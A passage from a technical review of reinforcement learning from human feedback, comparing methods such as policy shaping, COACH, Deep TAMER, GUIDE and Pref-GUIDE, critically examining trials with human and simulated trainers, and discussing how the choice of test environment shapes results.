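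When they assumed 55% accuracy for labels that were 80% correct, policy shaping did little better than learning alone. Assuming 100% accuracy sped up learning in these games, but they warn that overestimating the accuracy, C, can lead to a poor policy when feedback is rare.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), Pac-Man agents scored higher when trained with people's labels than with a program's. Twenty-six volunteers labelled recorded games, and the agents used a C of 0.7, where C is the assumed probability that a label is correct. On one board, agents averaged 462 points during training with people's labels, 444 with the program's and 426 with none. On the other, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The program was based on only one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as wrong.

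The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. Treating silence as approval improved learning, even when the instructions had said that silence would count against an action. However, the recorded moves were better than random, so approving all of them also worked better than disapproving of all of them. Treating silence as approval could hinder learning in a task where most moves are bad.

An agent can also follow direct instructions. In an experiment with people, *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) found that learning from spoken advice about what to do could work better than policy shaping.

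### Deep policy shaping

Counting labels for each state fails when the state is a camera image or a set of joint angles, because the agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a network that predicts the probability, y, that each action is right. For an approval, the training loss is

−log[Cy + (1 − C)(1 − y)]

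At C = 0.8, the loss can't exceed 1.61 however far the network's prediction is from the label, so one mistaken press has limited influence. Unlike FRESH, the method allows several actions to be right at once. The program also gradually pulls the predictions towards 50%, so the agent increasingly relies on its own experience. The method needs an off-policy learner, which can learn from actions chosen by some other rule.

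Wei and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-joint arm reaching for a target. A program labelled every tenth step for the first 10,000 steps. They compared it with a plain DQN and with DQN-TAMER, which chooses actions by a weighted sum of Q-values and predicted feedback. The percentages are changes in total reward relative to the plain DQN.

| Correct labels | Deep policy shaping, best settings | DQN-TAMER, best settings | Deep policy shaping, average settings | DQN-TAMER, average settings |
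|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35% | +25% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +15% | +1% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | +11% | −2% | −6% |

"Best" is the best of ten random settings and "average" is the mean over 100. The averages are more relevant to real trainers, because tuning would take too much of their time. By that measure, deep policy shaping was significantly better than DQN-TAMER only when every label was correct. It was again given the true accuracy of the labels, and all the feedback was simulated.

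### When a trainer stops praising a mastered action

Policy shaping assumes that trainers will keep judging a correct action to be correct. But trainers often praise an action while the agent is learning it and stop once the agent does it reliably.

Suppose an agent treats praise as reward and moves its estimate for an action a fifth of the way towards the latest feedback. Its estimate is 1 for an action it has mastered and 0.3 for a mediocre action that the trainer praised a few times early on. If the trainer is satisfied and stops praising the mastered action, and the agent counts silence as zero, six repetitions reduce that action's estimate to 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. The agent then switches to the mediocre action.

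COACH avoids this by treating feedback as an advantage. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, based it on actor–critic learning, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each one was than usual. In COACH, the trainer replaces the critic. After feedback f, the policy's parameters θ change by

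Δθ = α·f·∇log π(s, a)

where α is the learning rate and ∇log π(s, a) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Silence therefore changes nothing, and because an advantage shrinks as the agent improves, fading praise is what COACH expects.

TAMER ignores silence, so it avoids this form of the problem, but weaker praise can still cause it. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it moved forward. Suppose the model had predicted a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for moving. If a single press counts as 1 and the update shifts the prediction halfway towards that value, the prediction for staying drops to 2.5, below the prediction for moving. In COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes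 staying more likely.

The advantage can also change sign. MacGlashan and colleagues consider an action that is neither the best nor the worst. If three actions are worth 2, 6 and 10, the middle action has an advantage of +4 for an agent that always picks the worst and −4 for an agent that always picks the best. A trainer may therefore praise the middle action early on and punish it later without being inconsistent.

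### Do people judge relative to the agent's skill?

To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. The dog behaved badly, passably or well in the first two episodes and always passably in the third. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same first step | Median |
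|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog behave badly earlier tended to praise the same step that the others tended to punish. A model in which feedback depends only on the state and action can't explain this difference. The influence of earlier behaviour may also explain some of the apparent drift in trainers' ratings.

But the ratings don't match an advantage closely either. A dog that always behaves passably is doing no better or worse than usual, so its usual step has an advantage of zero. Yet people rated that step −18.3, no higher than the step of a dog that had got worse. People seem to judge both improvement and how well the behaviour meets a fixed standard, and COACH captures only improvement. The paper doesn't report how many people took part.

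MacGlashan and colleagues then ran three learners on a small grid, 99 times each, with a program giving three types of feedback.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the goal, penalties for bad squares | learned well | could fail | poor at first, reasonable after a change |
| Approval of correct actions | got caught in loops | best | nearly as good |
| Advantage | 14% of runs still failed after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | best |

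An eligibility trace was the change that helped COACH. It keeps a fading record of recent decisions, so one feedback signal can also adjust earlier actions. Each learner performed best with the type of feedback it was designed for, and COACH handled other types better than the other learners did.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can still settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor, γ. In their example, the agent chooses between 10 points now and 4 points now followed by 10 on the next step. The second option is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1. Their version, E-COACH, multiplies feedback at step t by γᵗ, and they prove that it converges with all three types of feedback.

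The proof for approval of correct actions assumes that the agent can always take another correct step. If the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal ten steps away, the ten approvals along the way are worth 9.6 at γ = 0.99, whereas alternating forever between a correct step and a wrong one is worth about 50. E-COACH maximises the sum of future feedback, so it can fall into the same loops as Q-learning.

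### COACH with deep networks in Minecraft

With the original COACH, which used hand-built image features, a trainer taught the wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only three of them. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to raw images from Minecraft. They first trained a network to compress 10,000 game images and then froze it, so the trainer's feedback had to adjust only two small layers.

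Deep COACH stores each feedback signal with up to ten of the steps before it and trains on these sequences repeatedly. It also keeps the action probabilities close together, so a few signals are enough to change the agent's most probable action and the trainer can see the agent respond.

Two of the paper's authors trained agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. In five trials of the first task, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block reliably, while the original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action. In three trials of the second task, only Deep COACH patrolled steadily. Deep TAMER kept stopping, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. The trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, as expected if feedback reflects an action's advantage.

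The trainers knew how the algorithm worked and had tuned the settings informally, so these trials show what an expert can achieve. Deep COACH also shares FRESH's problem with outdated praise. When it reuses old feedback, it corrects for changes in how often the agent picks an action, but not for changes in how the trainer would judge that action.

### Choosing a reading

The best way to use feedback depends mainly on whether the environment reward is reliable and what the trainer means by "good". Ho and colleagues found that most people use rewards to comment on actions, which is a reason not to sum them as reward by default. A designer can test a particular trainer by showing them the same move made by a clumsy agent and by a skilled one. If the trainer rates both the same, the ratings are labels for the move, but if they praise the clumsy agent and criticise the skilled one, the ratings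 are closer to advantages.

| Situation | Where to start | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| The environment reward is reliable and the agent learns Q-values | Action biasing with a fading weight | Performance drops as the weight fades and doesn't recover |
| Labels mean right or wrong, and their accuracy is known | Policy shaping | The trainer reverses labels for the same move as the agent improves |
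| There is no usable environment reward, and the trainer stays and praises improvement | COACH | The agent settles on a mediocre move that the trainer keeps praising |
| The trainer cares about something the environment reward omits | Adding feedback to the reward | The agent repeats a loop to collect praise |

A drop in performance under action biasing has two possible causes. The agent may have relied on the trainer's choices without learning good Q-values, in which case more training with the feedback weight at zero should restore its score. If the score is fine but the trainer dislikes the behaviour, the environment reward omits something the trainer wants, and feedback that only guides exploration can't add it to the reward.

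## What trials with human trainers found

Much of the evidence for choosing between these methods comes from small tasks, simulated trainers or researchers who trained their own agents. In a smaller number of trials, a deep network learned from feedback given by people other than the researchers. These trials differ in nearly everything that could affect the outcome, including whether the agent also received the environment reward. To interpret a score, it helps to know who gave the feedback, how many times the researchers repeated the training and what they compared the result with.

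### Two trials in Atari Bowling

In *Deep TAMER*, nine people each trained one agent to play Atari Bowling. Each trainer first played two games, partly to learn the game, and then practised giving feedback for ten minutes. The experimenters then reset the agent, and the trainer taught it for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 feedback signals. After about seven minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' own average, and by the end it had passed a professional game tester's score. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers, and the other three roughly matched theirs.

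Five people also trained agents with the original TAMER, following the same procedure. Those agents learned nothing useful, probably because a linear model can't extract useful information from raw pixels. Deep TAMER had the advantage of pretraining as well as depth. Before the trainers started, the researchers had trained its image-processing layers on screens from random play, and the 15 minutes don't include that step.

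Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also failed to learn in 15 minutes. They normally train for much longer, so a better comparison is with fully trained agents, which scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270 in earlier work.

Xiao and colleagues report an average of 187 for FRESH in the same game, 21.4% above a human expert's score of about 154. In Skiing, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, FRESH averaged −4400, the same as the expert. Each average covers five runs, each with different feedback and a different random start. Xiao and colleagues mention "a human operator" but don't give the number of people, so the feedback may have come from five trainers or only one.

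The Skiing agent also scored better than the feedback network when the network chose the actions itself. The agent must therefore have learned something from the environment reward that the network had not learned from the labels.

Xiao and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from the literature, including 70.5 for Double DQN in Bowling, and did not run their own learner with the feedback weight set to zero. Small differences in code cannot explain a gap of more than 100 points. But FRESH also penalises the agent when the screen barely changes, which could have helped even without a trainer. The closest thing to a control is the Bowling test with state labels alone, which presumably kept the penalty. The agents in that test did not reach a high score.

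Xiao and colleagues report that Deep TAMER averaged around 180 in Bowling, with a best score of around 200. FRESH's seven-point lead is small compared with the differences between individual agents, and only FRESH learned from the game's score.

### A trial with simulated observers

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used programs instead of human trainers for nearly all their results. They tested the method, a form of action biasing with a fading weight, in two small grid worlds. In Maze, the agent had to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid, starting five squares away. In Taxi, it had to pick up a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid and drop them off elsewhere, so the right direction changed after the pickup.

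The simulated observer signalled approval when a move brought the agent closer to its target and disapproval otherwise. To make it more like a person, the researchers had it miss some moves, stop giving feedback partway through training and respond late. Of its signals, 30% arrived immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late.

Over 30 runs per condition, DQN-TAMER learned faster and performed better at the end than three other agents: a plain DQN, Deep TAMER, and a DQN that added the feedback to its reward. This agrees with Knox and Stone's earlier finding that feedback works better for choosing actions than as extra reward. But the comparison with the added-reward DQN doesn't isolate that effect, because the two agents also handled delayed feedback differently. DQN-TAMER spreads each signal over recent steps, while the added-reward DQN apparently credited it to the current step,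 which would have been wrong 70% of the time. Arakawa and colleagues found that feedback could make learning worse if the agent ignored the delay.

The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes DQN-TAMER's advantage as slight and questions whether the simulated feedback had the biases and shifting standards of real trainers. In Maze, the program that simulated the feedback measured distance as the number of squares across plus the number up or down, ignoring walls, so it gave negative feedback on necessary detours. A real person took part only in a demonstration, in which a camera read their facial expressions while a small robot car explored a maze.

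### Fifty people with no training

For GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks and asked them only to assess how well the agent was doing. Each person rated an agent for ten minutes per task before the feedback model took over. The researchers paid $20 per session, and their software could run several sessions in parallel, so all 50 people took part within a week. Most earlier studies had used fewer than five people, often including the designers.

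The main comparison was with DDPG, the same learner without feedback. The researchers also tested a second standard learner, a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions, and DDPG with a dense reward, which the agent receives at every step. They wrote the dense reward by hand for the two maze tasks, finding treasure and hide-and-seek. It rewarded the agent for exploring until the target came into view, and then for getting closer.

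In the maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 points higher than DDPG's and up to 50 points higher than Deep TAMER's. It also reached the ordinary learners' level in half the training time. The lead over DDPG is more informative, since Deep TAMER had no access to the environment reward. For the full group of 50, Zhang and colleagues report a lead over Deep TAMER of up to 40 points but describe the lead over DDPG only as "a large margin".

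Part of the benefit came early. After two minutes of feedback, agents in the treasure hunt were uncovering the maze faster than DDPG agents. Later in training, both groups explored at similar rates. This analysis included only five DDPG runs and the agents trained by the 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests.

In Bowling, all the methods performed similarly, with GUIDE only slightly ahead of DDPG. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed badly in the Atari trials, and the results differ here probably because this is a different game. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) explain in *CREW*, which describes the software, that the score for each roll is the number of pins hit. The agent makes one decision per roll, choosing where to release the ball, when to steer it and in which direction.

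A strike therefore earns its reward immediately instead of a turn late, and the agent doesn't have to work out which of many video frames mattered. These changes removed most of the difficulty that a trainer could have helped with, so the near-tie is weak evidence against using feedback in Atari Bowling. The scores aren't comparable either, since ten rolls can earn at most 100 points. The measurement was also rough, because the researchers tested each Bowling agent on a single game at each checkpoint, compared with 100 episodes in the maze tasks.

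### An impossible correlation

Before the training sessions, each trainer took six cognitive tests, including rotating shapes mentally, predicting the path of a moving ball and recognising a maze from a video. The 15 highest scorers trained agents that did better than those of the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation of 7.522 between the trainers' test ranking and their agents' performance, with a p-value of 0.001.

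The figure must be an error, because a Pearson correlation always lies between −1 and 1. A misplaced decimal point doesn't explain it well. The usual significance test for a correlation r between two measurements of n people is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 50 people, a correlation of 0.7522 gives a t of about 7.9, which would happen by chance less than once in a million trials. A p-value of 0.001 would instead correspond to a correlation of about 0.45. If the p-value is right, the tests account for about a fifth of the variation between agents, but it would be unwise to rely on either the reported correlation or the p-value.

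Another reason for caution about the finer results is that six tests and three tasks make 18 pairs, so about one would look significant at the usual 5% level even if none of the tests mattered.

### New agents from old recordings

For Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen reused the 50 people's recorded ratings instead of recruiting new trainers. They reloaded each agent as it was when its trainer left and continued training with different feedback models, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze tasks. Ji and Chen report that each person originally gave five minutes of feedback in Bowling, but Zhang and colleagues report ten minutes for every task.

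In both maze tasks, agents trained with the voting version beat DDPG with the hand-written dense reward. Zhang and colleagues had treated that reward as an upper limit on what human feedback could achieve, since experts had designed it and it contained no noise or delay, but it was evidently not the best possible reward.

The voting result provides less independent evidence than the number of agents may suggest. Voting produces one final reward model per task, and all the agents learn from that model. Results from 50 agents show that the model works from many starting points, but not whether ratings from another 50 people would produce an equally good one.

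Two experiments on robot arms also used recordings, in this case of brain activity. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a brief electrical response called an error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can detect. The response is involuntary, so a trainer wouldn't have to press anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, reports success rates for a simulated arm whose extra reward came from recordings of 12 people watching a real robot. The network that decoded the recordings was usually 70% to 90% accurate.

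Kim trained five agents per person for 150,000 steps each. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the brain signals, 54% with a dense hand-written reward and never with the sparse reward alone. Kim calls the first two results comparable, which is generous for a gap of 15 points. The success rates had standard deviations of about 40 points, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

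In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) applied the same recordings to another task with obstacles and trained for 250,000 steps.

| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

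In this study, a weight of 0.5 was worse than no feedback, although the best weight in Kim's thesis was 0.7. The tasks, training times and formulas for turning brain signals into reward all differed, so neither weight can be assumed to suit another task. Kim and colleagues conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but average collisions rose at weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

A more basic problem is that the paper describes the program replaying people's recorded responses in sequence, but doesn't mention any step that matches them to what the simulated arm was doing. If there was no such step, the feedback was unrelated to the arm's behaviour, and the improvement needs another explanation. If the responses were matched, a program had to decide when the arm had made a mistake, and the brain data only added realistic noise to its judgements. Either way, these experiments don't yet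 show that a person's brain activity can train a robot they are watching.

### Ratings and comparisons without an environment reward

Two other recent trials used newly collected human feedback, but replaced the environment reward instead of adding to it. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, tested R4, a method that learns a reward that puts video clips in the same order as a person's ratings. Eight people rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target (Reacher), a one-legged robot hopping forward (Hopper), or both, which gave seven sets of ratings for Reacher and six for Hopper.

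People could choose how many rating levels to use and skip clips. They used between 4 and 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns. For each person and task, the researchers trained five reward models on 100 ratings, then trained one agent on each model. They did the same with RbRL, an earlier rating-based method.

| Task | R4, mean final return | RbRL, mean final return |
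|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 ± 6.7 | −44.6 ± 5.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 |

Both differences are statistically significant. The printed statistics for Hopper fit the expected sample of six, but those for Reacher fit a sample of five instead of the expected seven.

R4 outperformed RbRL, but its agents may still have performed poorly. The Reacher clips that people rated were as long as a full episode and had an average return of −13.3. If the clips' and agents' returns are on the same scale, agents trained on those ratings performed worse than the typical clip. Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between human and simulated ratings, so the raters' inconsistency was probably not the main cause of the poor performance.

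The other trial, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), compared an interface that showed people the usual pair of clips with one that let them compare whole groups at once. Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used each interface for 21 minutes. Fixing the time instead of the number of answers was sensible, because comparing groups is meant to let people express more preferences per minute. The group interface produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the interfaces were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the group interface would occur about 17% of the time, so this is encouraging but far from conclusive.

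### The trials side by side

| Trial | Tasks | People and runs | Feedback | Main comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep TAMER* | Atari Bowling | 9 people, one agent each | 15 minutes, about 1,000 signals | Trainers' own scores | 6 of 9 agents beat their trainer |
| Xiao and colleagues, FRESH | Atari Bowling and Skiing | Number of people not given; 5 runs per game | 500 or 5,000 labels, then more during training | Published scores | 187 in Bowling, −4400 in Skiing |
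| Arakawa and colleagues, DQN-TAMER | Maze and Taxi | Simulated observers, 30 runs per condition | Varied by design | DQN with and without feedback, Deep TAMER | DQN-TAMER best |
| Zhang and colleagues, GUIDE | Simplified Bowling, two maze tasks | 50 people, one agent each per task | 10 minutes per task | Same learner without feedback | Near-tie in Bowling, up to 30 points more success in mazes |
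| Ji and Chen, Pref-GUIDE | Same as GUIDE | Same 50 people | Recorded ratings | GUIDE, hand-written dense reward | Voting beat GUIDE in all three tasks and the dense reward in both mazes |
| Kim | Simulated arm moving a can | 12 people, 5 runs each | Recorded brain signals | Sparse and dense rewards | 39% success, against 0% and 54% |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulated arm with obstacles | 12 people, 5 runs each at the best weight | Recorded brain signals | Sparse reward | 37% success at the best weight, against 22% |
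| *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Robot movement | 10 experienced users | 21 minutes per interface | Comparing pairs | Better policy in 7 of 10 sessions |
| Kharyal and colleagues, R4 | Reacher and Hopper | 8 people, 5 reward models each per task | 100 ratings per task | RbRL | Higher return in both tasks |

No 2025 or 2026 trial in this table added people's live feedback to an agent's reward while they watched it learn. Coroiu and colleagues collected live feedback for their 2026 experiment but did not use it to train a robot. GUIDE's 2024 sessions therefore remain the main evidence on live reward shaping with people who did not help design the method.

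### Where feedback made the most difference

Across the trials that kept the environment reward, feedback helped most when the agent earned little useful reward by itself, as one would expect if trainers mainly help the agent find its first successes. The size of the benefit therefore depends partly on researchers' choices, such as how sparse to make the reward and when to stop training. Kim's arm never succeeded without feedback in the last third of 150,000 steps, but it might have with more training.

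However, agents trained without human feedback don't always catch up with longer training. In Atari Bowling, the published agents still scored around 70 or less after more than 100 million frames. In the maze tasks, Pref-GUIDE's voting agents still outperformed DDPG after an hour.

Several trials also suggest that trainers need not be good at the task. Most Deep TAMER trainers produced an agent that could outplay them, and GUIDE's trainers had no experience with its tasks. Results still differed between individual trainers, so the agents depended on them in other ways.

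### When the trainer matters more than the method

The treasure hunt is the clearest example of the choice of trainers deciding which method won. With the same task and algorithms, Pref-GUIDE's individual models beat GUIDE when trained by the top 15 trainers but did slightly worse across all 50. A researcher who had recruited only people like the top 15 would have recommended a method that was no improvement for the wider group.

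The brain-signal results varied similarly. Kim's agents earned higher returns than agents with the dense reward for some of the 12 people, and lower returns for others. In the trial of group comparisons, the standard interface did better in three of the ten sessions. Either trial could easily have led to the opposite conclusion if it had included only one or two people.

In the rating study, by contrast, the choice of method mattered more than the choice of rater, even though the raters used very different scales. In Hopper, R4's average lead over RbRL was 686, while the standard deviation between raters was 239 with R4 and 364 with RbRL. In Reacher, the lead was 17 and the standard deviations were about 6 or 7. The raters may have mattered less because they all judged clips from a fixed collection and had written guidance on what counted as good behaviour. Live trainers, however, affect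 what the agent does next, so early differences between them can grow.

Pref-GUIDE's voting reduced the differences between trainers by pooling their judgements. Its agents did about as well with all 50 trainers as with the top 15, unlike those trained with GUIDE or the individual models. That consistency may matter more than a slightly higher average to someone who can't choose their trainers.

It is hard to tell how much of the variation in the live trials came from the trainers. In Deep TAMER and GUIDE, each person trained one agent per task, so when one person's agent did better than another's, the reason may have been better feedback or a luckier random start. Kim and Kharyal and colleagues could train five agents from each person's data because the feedback already existed. With live feedback, people would have to come back and train each new agent from scratch, and by the second session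 they would have had more practice.

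## Choosing test environments, and people or simulated trainers

Because live feedback is costly to repeat, trials with people rarely cover more than two or three environments, and the result can depend heavily on which ones the researchers choose. Researchers who want wider coverage usually replace the human trainer with a program, but a person might not have produced the same result.

### What the common environments can test

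Most researchers choose from ready-made suites. The table combines the environments most relevant to human feedback with some larger suites listed in *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces its own suite.

| Suite | Tasks | Reward | Can a person judge by watching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Dozens of games; human-feedback papers use 1 to 9 | Points, frequent in some games and very rare in others | Usually, after playing for a few minutes |
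| CREW | 4 | Pins per roll, or −1 per step and +10 for success; researchers set the fourth task's reward | Yes |
| Minecraft (MineRL) | Open-ended | Depends on the task | Yes, for short tasks |
| Procgen | 16 families of generated games | Points | Usually |
| OpenAI Gym robots | 8 in the main human-feedback study | Every step, for speed, posture or distance, minus a penalty for effort | Movement yes, effort no |
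| DeepMind Control Suite | About 20 | Every step, between 0 and 1 | Mostly |
| Meta-World | 50 robot-arm tasks | Every step, plus a test of success | Yes |
| MMBench (2026) | 200, from games and robotics | Varies | Varies |
| Building2Building (2026) | 6,000 buildings | Every step, for temperature and energy use | No |

Atari games suit research on delayed reward because they differ widely in when they award points. In the driving game Enduro, points arrive continuously as the car moves, while in Montezuma's Revenge an agent can play for a long time without earning any. People can follow most of the games, although Christiano and colleagues told their labellers to play each one for five minutes before labelling. They suspected that short clips of Q*bert were still confusing.

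CREW is the platform behind GUIDE, and its trainers watch the same images that the agent learns from. Its four tasks are Bowling, a treasure hunt, and two-player and team versions of hide-and-seek. Because it can run sessions in parallel, it is the best of these suites for studying differences between trainers. Results from CREW also show the value of adding environments. In *CREW*, Zhang and colleagues had 50 people train a version of Deep TAMER on three tasks instead of Bowling alone. With the 15 trainers who did best on the cognitive tests, Deep TAMER beat ordinary learners by about 10 points in Bowling and learned faster in the treasure hunt, but did no better at hide-and-seek. Ji and Chen reused these tasks, so much of the recent evidence on live feedback comes from one small set of tasks.

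Minecraft adds a first-person view of a three-dimensional world. Deep COACH's trainers could easily see whether the agent had reached the gold block, but a task lasting hours would be much harder to judge from moment to moment.

A person watching a simulated robot can see whether it moves forward but not how hard its motors are working, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for effort from the Gym tasks. If a designer leaves such a term in, trainers' judgements will differ from the reward however carefully they watch.

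Building2Building has the most environments but is the least suited to human trainers. Its agents control heating and ventilation, and they lose reward for missing the target temperature and, in some tasks, for using energy. A trainer would have to judge the agent's performance from charts. The suite is better for testing whether an agent can cope with a different building, goal or set of controls. Its 6,000 buildings are 1,000 generated variants of each of six types, so they are less varied than 6,000 unrelated buildings would be.

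### Games chosen because algorithms failed

Xiao and colleagues chose Bowling and Skiing for FRESH because people played them well and the leading algorithms played them badly. Such games are a sensible place to look for a benefit, since the trainer knows something the algorithm hasn't discovered, but the results don't show whether FRESH would help in games where people have no such advantage. In Pong, for example, agents trained with Christiano and colleagues' method on simulated comparisons averaged about 20 points out of a possible 21. FRESH could hardly improve on that, and a poor feedback model might lower the score.

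Bowling and Skiing are both difficult because rewards arrive late. In Skiing, for example, the agent has to steer through gates but receives the reward for them only at the end of the game. Success in both games is good evidence that FRESH can help with late rewards, but weaker evidence that it can help in games that are hard because the agent must explore widely or react to an opponent.

Other researchers have chosen environments for practical reasons that also limit their conclusions. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept six games from earlier work, dropped Space Invaders because they had no expert demonstrations of it, and added three games that are hard to explore. To save participants' time, Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, limited their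 human study to two tasks that agents could learn from fewer than 50 comparisons. This leaves open whether their method works with people on harder tasks.

A study can support a general claim by stating which group of environments the claim covers, then testing all of them or a random sample. Atari games in which people outscore a standard DQN would be a reasonable group. Testing only two hand-picked games from that group supports a much narrower claim.

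### The same name can hide a different task

The Bowling that Zhang and colleagues used for GUIDE shares little with the Atari game beyond its name.

| | Atari Bowling (FRESH) | CREW Bowling (GUIDE) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Nothing, up, down or fire, chosen many times per roll | Three continuous values per roll: release position, distance before steering, and direction |
| Points for knocking down every pin | At the end of the next turn | Immediately after the roll |
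| Highest possible score | 270 | 100 |

Even small differences between test environments can change which method looks best. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared two versions of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The DeepMind Control Suite version has an extra joint and continues the episode after the robot falls, while the Gym version ends it. The researchers ran each algorithm 30 times. On the Gym version, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment did as well as or better than soft actor–critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that doesn't learn one. On the other version, SAC did poorly, but the two model-based algorithms earned no reward.

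The early ending seemed the likely cause of the difference between the two versions, so Voelcker and colleagues removed it from the Gym version. Only one of the three algorithms got much worse, so the ending doesn't explain most of the difference. None of these agents learned from people, but results from human feedback may also depend on the version used. Kharyal and colleagues used the Gym Hopper for their human ratings, and their result may not hold for the other Hopper.

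Preparing a task for human feedback can also change the task. Christiano and colleagues hid the score and the end of each game from their Atari agents, because the end of a game reveals that something went wrong. Ibarz and colleagues did the same, and their agents never learned to surface in Seaquest, where a submarine must come up for air. A small penalty had replaced the end of the game, and the extra time for shooting enemies outweighed it.

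### Why wide comparisons use simulated trainers

Ibarz and colleagues tested three training methods on nine games, with four label budgets and three runs of each combination, for a total of 324 agents and about a million labels. People would have needed about 1,400 hours to provide that many labels, at the 750 an hour the researchers assumed. They used a program to provide all of these labels, and repeated only one of the methods with people, at the two largest budgets.

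A simulated trainer usually compares two clips by their true reward and prefers the one that earned more. It is fast, and the researcher can set its error rate. It is less helpful when the reward is sparse, because neither clip may have earned anything, and the trainer can then only report a tie. Ibarz and colleagues got many ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a person might still have recognised a promising move.

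In reward shaping, the agent already receives the environment reward, so a simulated trainer that merely repeats it gives the agent no new information. To stand in for a person, the simulated trainer needs information about the future, such as the distance to the goal or the values learned by an agent that has already mastered the task. The test then partly measures the quality of that information.

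### People and programs labelling the same tasks

Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated labels on eight robot tasks and seven Atari games. On the robot tasks, 700 human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, except on one task where human labels did better. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels gave results similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of simulated labels, and often comparable to those from 3,300 simulated labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level.

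People did better than the program in two environments, Ant and Enduro. Ant is a four-legged robot, and the written instructions told labellers to prefer robots standing upright. A program could have followed the same rule, so the advantage may have come more from the instructions than from human judgement. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the program rewarded only points. Each human result came from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks.

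In Enduro, human trainers may have done better than simulated ones in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 study because they made up for a learner that explored badly. With simulated labels, the agent scored zero because it rarely overtook other cars by chance. Ibarz and colleagues' agent, which used a form of DQN, scored about 1,600 with 6,800 simulated labels and no demonstrations, so a different learner might have removed the human trainers' advantage.

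In the 2018 experiments, which also gave the agents expert demonstrations, human labels beat simulated ones only in the shooting game Beamrider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and similar in most of the other games. The labellers were contractors who got between 5% and 10% of labels wrong. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the simulated labels at similar rates, performance fell a little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

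Random labelling errors therefore probably don't explain the poor results in Pong and Breakout. The labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agents sometimes let the ball go past to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down deaths, which the game doesn't punish, and the agent became passive. A simulated trainer that flips some of its answers at random would not have revealed these problems, because its answers are still based on the game's own reward.

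### Simulating different kinds of mistake

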